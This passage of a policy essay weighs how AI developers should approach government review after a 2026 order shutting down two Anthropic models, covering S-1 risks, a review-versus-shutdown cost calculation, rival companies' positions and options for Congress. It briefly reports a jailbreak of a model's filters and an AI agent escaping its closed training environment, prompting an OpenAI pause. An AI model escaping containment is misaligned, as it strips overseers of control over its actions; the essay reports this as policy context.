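Some people thought Anthropic had brought the June shutdown on itself. AInauten's newsletter item *Who decides when AI is too dangerous?* blamed "the downside of its own safety messaging". Amodei had called on a Wednesday for a power to block releases, and Commerce blocked two of his company's models that Friday, which makes this explanation seem plausible.

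Nobody has published evidence that the essay caused the order. Even David Sacks defended the order by citing the jailbreak, which Amazon's researchers would presumably have reported whatever Amodei had written that week. The later request to OpenAI, which had not asked for such a power, also suggests officials were reacting at least partly to the models.

A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview alarmed officials in Washington in April, so by June they were ready to believe that a hole in Fable's filters might release something dangerous. But Anthropic was describing abilities it had measured, and keeping quiet about them would have been worse.

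The order also differed from what the company had asked for. Quartz reported that the company's proposal combined the power to block with independent evaluations, but the order contained only the block. By making that proposal, the company had not agreed to be blocked without an evaluation.

Because of the essay, Anthropic could not argue that governments should never recall a model, so it objected to the process and the evidence instead. That objection is consistent with the essay but harder to make in one evening than plain opposition to recalls.

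### Secrets, staff, lawsuits and investors

Anthropic wants regulation, but its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before its first public share sale, describes how regulation could hurt the company. Companies list every risk they can think of in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning doesn't mean the company expects the harm to happen. Even so, the filing gives some idea of what a developer fears from government.

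The systems differ most in predictability. Under Anthropic's proposed statute, a developer could read the thresholds and the list of violations before training a model. Hassabis's Standards Body would publish a timetable but keep its tests secret. Under the current executive arrangement, a developer may not know the threshold, or which legal power officials will use if they object to a model. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), Anthropic told investors that actions like the June controls could happen again. Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (2026) adds that the company fears it could face enforcement that similar rivals might escape. Anthropic also listed the White House's pre-deployment framework as a risk, although it cooperates with the review.

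Any serious review exposes secrets, and developers care who sees them. Confidentiality rules can bind a government regulator's staff, with penalties for leaks. An industry-funded body might have rivals' employees on its board or technical committees, so it would need strict rules about who could read a company's files. In an executive review, the officials who examine a model may work for agencies that buy AI systems, and could learn things that help them bargain over a contract.

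Foreign employees and customers have the most to fear from executive control, because export and immigration law both depend on nationality. Rahman (2026) reports in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* that Anthropic warned of "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". The government approved 219 of the company's workers for H-1B visas, which are for specialised jobs, between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years. A regulator that judged models by their abilities would have no obvious reason to consider an engineer's nationality, though it might bar foreigners from reviews that used classified evidence.

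Strict American rules of any kind could also help foreign competitors. Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, reports that Anthropic warned investors about rivals in less regulated countries growing faster. Anthropic also expects Washington might restrict its dealings with customers linked to China, or require technical controls on who can use its models.

American law has no general rule on whether government approval protects a developer from lawsuits. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that federal approval of a medical device blocks many state-law claims against its maker, but the next year it let a patient sue over the warning label on an approved drug. Congress would have to choose a rule for AI. OpenAI's blueprint would keep companies liable for severe harm, with no blanket exemption, but the Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI states this as a single principle and leaves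 others to work out a usable standard. A voluntary White House review offers no immunity. If officials had raised a concern and the company launched anyway, a victim's lawyers would want the correspondence as evidence.

According to Nolan, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A regulator can't change that, but insurers might find it easier to price smaller risks if every developer published comparable test results.

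Investors can accept a known cost more easily than an order that arrives without warning. After the June shutdown, the forecaster FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its shares by late May 2027 from about 88 percent to 78 percent. It reasoned that Anthropic would have to explain in its filing that the government could switch off its best product at short notice, and that regulators might ask for more detail. Anthropic published the filing in October, so the order did not cause a long delay at that stage. Shareholders could not easily force Anthropic to stop lobbying, because after the sale a company owned by Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters.

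The effect on a developer's reputation is harder to predict. Newcomer and Dotan (2026) argued that Anthropic's request for regulation was good marketing because it was sincere. A favourable finding from an independent regulator would help such a company more than its own assurances. Approval from the White House may look like a favour, and disapproval can frighten customers even when undeserved. Anthropic told investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

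### A certain delay against a possible shutdown

A calculation shows when a developer should prefer a guaranteed review to the risk of a sudden order. Every dollar figure and probability in it is invented. The 30 days is the executive order's maximum review period, and the 18 days is how long the June export controls lasted.

Northgate, the imaginary company from earlier sections, expects its new model Alder to add $1 million a day to its profits, compared with selling only its older model. A 30-day review before launch would cost it $30 million. If Northgate launches without a review, it risks an order to switch Alder off for 18 days, which would cost $18 million in lost profits. Some customers would also leave for good and others would demand discounts. Northgate estimates that these lasting losses would cost another $132 million, bringing the total to $150 million.

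If the chance of a shutdown is *p*, launching without a review has an expected cost of *p* × $150 million. This equals the review's $30 million cost when *p* is 20 percent. If passing the review removes the risk of a shutdown, Northgate should prefer the review when it thinks that risk is above 20 percent.

| Change to the assumptions | Cost of review | Cost of shutdown | Break-even chance of a shutdown |
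|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30 million | $150 million | 20% |
| Every customer returns, with no lasting damage | $30 million | $18 million | None, even if a shutdown is certain |
| Lasting damage doubles | $30 million | $282 million | 11% |
| Northgate can do 20 days of the review while finishing Alder | $10 million | $150 million | 7% |
| The review takes 90 days | $90 million | $150 million | 60% |
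| Northgate releases two such models in a year and faces one possible shutdown | $60 million | $150 million | 40% |
| A 5% risk of shutdown remains after the review | $30 million | $150 million | 25% |

The result depends mostly on whether customers come back. If they all do, the review costs more than a shutdown because 30 days is longer than 18. Anthropic's results don't show how many customers it lost. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, which began the day Fable 5 returned, up 45 percent in three months. He thought this growth was slow for Anthropic, but gave reasons other than the shutdown, including stronger rivals and Fable's data rules. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and it admits that this has real drawbacks with customers.

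Revenue of $16.8 billion a quarter is about $183 million a day. If a tenth of that depended on the newest model, an 18-day shutdown would cost about $330 million in sales, not counting later losses from customers who left permanently.

A cautious company might accept a review even below the break-even point, much as people buy insurance that costs more than their expected losses. The company would also lose fewer customers during the review if its rivals had to wait too. A developer of open models has reason to avoid a review, which protects it from very little because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

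The calculation also leaves out the effects on everyone except Northgate. Suppose the review has a 1 percent chance of preventing an accident that would do $10 billion of damage to other people. On average, it would prevent $100 million of damage, more than three times what it costs the company. A review can therefore be worth having even when the developer would be better off without it, which is the usual reason for making one compulsory.

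### Where the companies stand

Nearly all the leading American developers now accept some government testing before release, but they agree much less about whether a bad result should stop a release. Anthropic and OpenAI are on opposite sides of that question, but both thought the June interventions were excessive for the safety problems officials had found, according to Claims Journal.

Anthropic has kept asking for binding law since then. At the end of November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, along with the voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them. He argued that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developer is willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that Amodei's most novel proposal is a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that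 build the next generation of AI, and reports that a 14-day version already operates inside Anthropic. This goes further than a release rule because it would slow work done before there is anything to release. Terry (2026) says in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

OpenAI has moved closer to accepting limits, but not to accepting a regulator that enforces them. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic both backed slowing AI development, a rare moment of agreement according to *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026). That month, OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where it was being trained. On 23 November, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that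 Jakub Pachocki had proposed using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure of progress.

A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman built on it by calling for AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to loosen the limit as safety methods improve. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

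In June OpenAI named an evaluator, CAISI, but didn't want it to have the power to stop a release. In November it described a condition for going further but named nobody to enforce it. Combining the two would come close to what Anthropic wants, but OpenAI hasn't done so. Perplexity alone would also be an odd basis for a veto. It measures how well a model predicts, not how well its safeguards work, and two models with the same score could carry very different risks.

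Google DeepMind's Hassabis supports a power to block releases only once voluntary testing has proved reliable. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the plan. Claims Journal doesn't report which parts they liked, so their praise is weak evidence that Microsoft or OpenAI would accept the compulsory stage. Microsoft's existing agreement with CAISI includes no veto.

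Meta's position is less clear. It attended the White House meeting in August, which shows little more than a willingness to talk. In July 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The refusal makes Meta unlikely to support a veto, though it could still accept a different set of rules.

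Open-weight developers don't have a single position either, as their disagreement over the White House framework showed. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips run both open and closed models, has disagreed with Amodei all year over open models and China, according to Parekh. An open developer could consistently support testing and oppose a veto, since a refusal that may only require a hosted model's developer to add a filter and try again may prevent an open model's weights from ever being released.

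### What to ask Congress for

A developer that wants regulation can ask Congress to put a power to block models and strict limits on that power in the same statute. The best argument for this is that Congress may never pass the limits if it grants the power first. Officials who already hold a power have little reason to give part of it up, and the June order showed that they can improvise one from laws on other subjects. A single statute could also make its own procedure the only lawful way to stop a model on safety grounds, as the FRONTIER Act tries to do for imminent catastrophic risks.

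The danger is that the power to block releases survives without its limits. Legislators could drop the limits during negotiations, or a court could strike them down later, as the Supreme Court did with the FTC commissioners' job protection in *Slaughter*. A developer could ask for a clause that ends the power to block if a court strikes down its main limits, but the country might then lose its regulator in the middle of an emergency. The president would also have to sign a law restricting his own officials, or two-thirds of both houses would have to override his veto. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but they would still need many Republican votes for an override.

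The veto is a reason to start with a weak regulator. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the new Congress to want heavy-handed rules and the administration to resist them, but sees room for a light-touch law that both could accept. Such a law might require developers to publish test results and give CAISI a permanent budget but no power to block releases. CAISI's staff could then learn which tests predict real harm before anyone used them to stop a product. If the tests turned out to be poor, developers would have done some extra paperwork but would not have lost a year's sales.

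A weak regulator leaves the stronger executive powers in place. A developer could spend months satisfying CAISI and still receive an export letter the day after launch. A weak law may also reduce the pressure for a better one until a disaster happens. Congress would then write the stronger version in a hurry, when it would be most likely to forget the limits. A developer that seeks a weak regulator should at least ask for a rule requiring officials to explain any restriction that contradicts CAISI's findings.

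The remaining option for developers is to favor voluntary review and ask for no new law. Officials can change a voluntary process in weeks as models improve, and it creates no permanent veto for a later president to abuse. It also has powerful supporters. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said in September that the companies had a responsibility to make AI safe. When Amodei called for a slower pace, Sacks told the companies to go ahead, since they were the frontier.

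Sacks's reply is fair to a company that can afford to slow down alone, but customers may move to a faster rival, which then gets the revenue to build the next model. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's filing that the company would not limit the pace of its development unless the rest of the industry did too. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". An agreement among companies might solve this, but the companies would need protection from antitrust law and a way to detect cheating. After June, no developer could safely assume that it was free to refuse a voluntary review.

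Some critics would reject all three choices because they think companies should not design their own regulator. Their best argument applies even to developers acting in good faith. A developer knows far better than Congress which rules would cost it little and cost others a lot, and it tends to mistake its own habits for good practice. Whoever writes the first draft also decides what everyone else argues about. If Anthropic proposes a list of four catastrophic risks, a legislator who cares about fraud or lost jobs has to explain why the list should be longer.

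On the other hand, Congress can't write a useful rule about classifiers or model weights without talking to people who have built them, and a published proposal is easier to criticize than a private conversation with a senator. Both views can hold if companies and legislators do different jobs. Developers can explain what a test measures, how long it takes and what it costs. They are poorly placed to decide who should hold the power, who hears their appeals and how large their fines should be, because they have a stake in the answers and no special knowledge of those questions.
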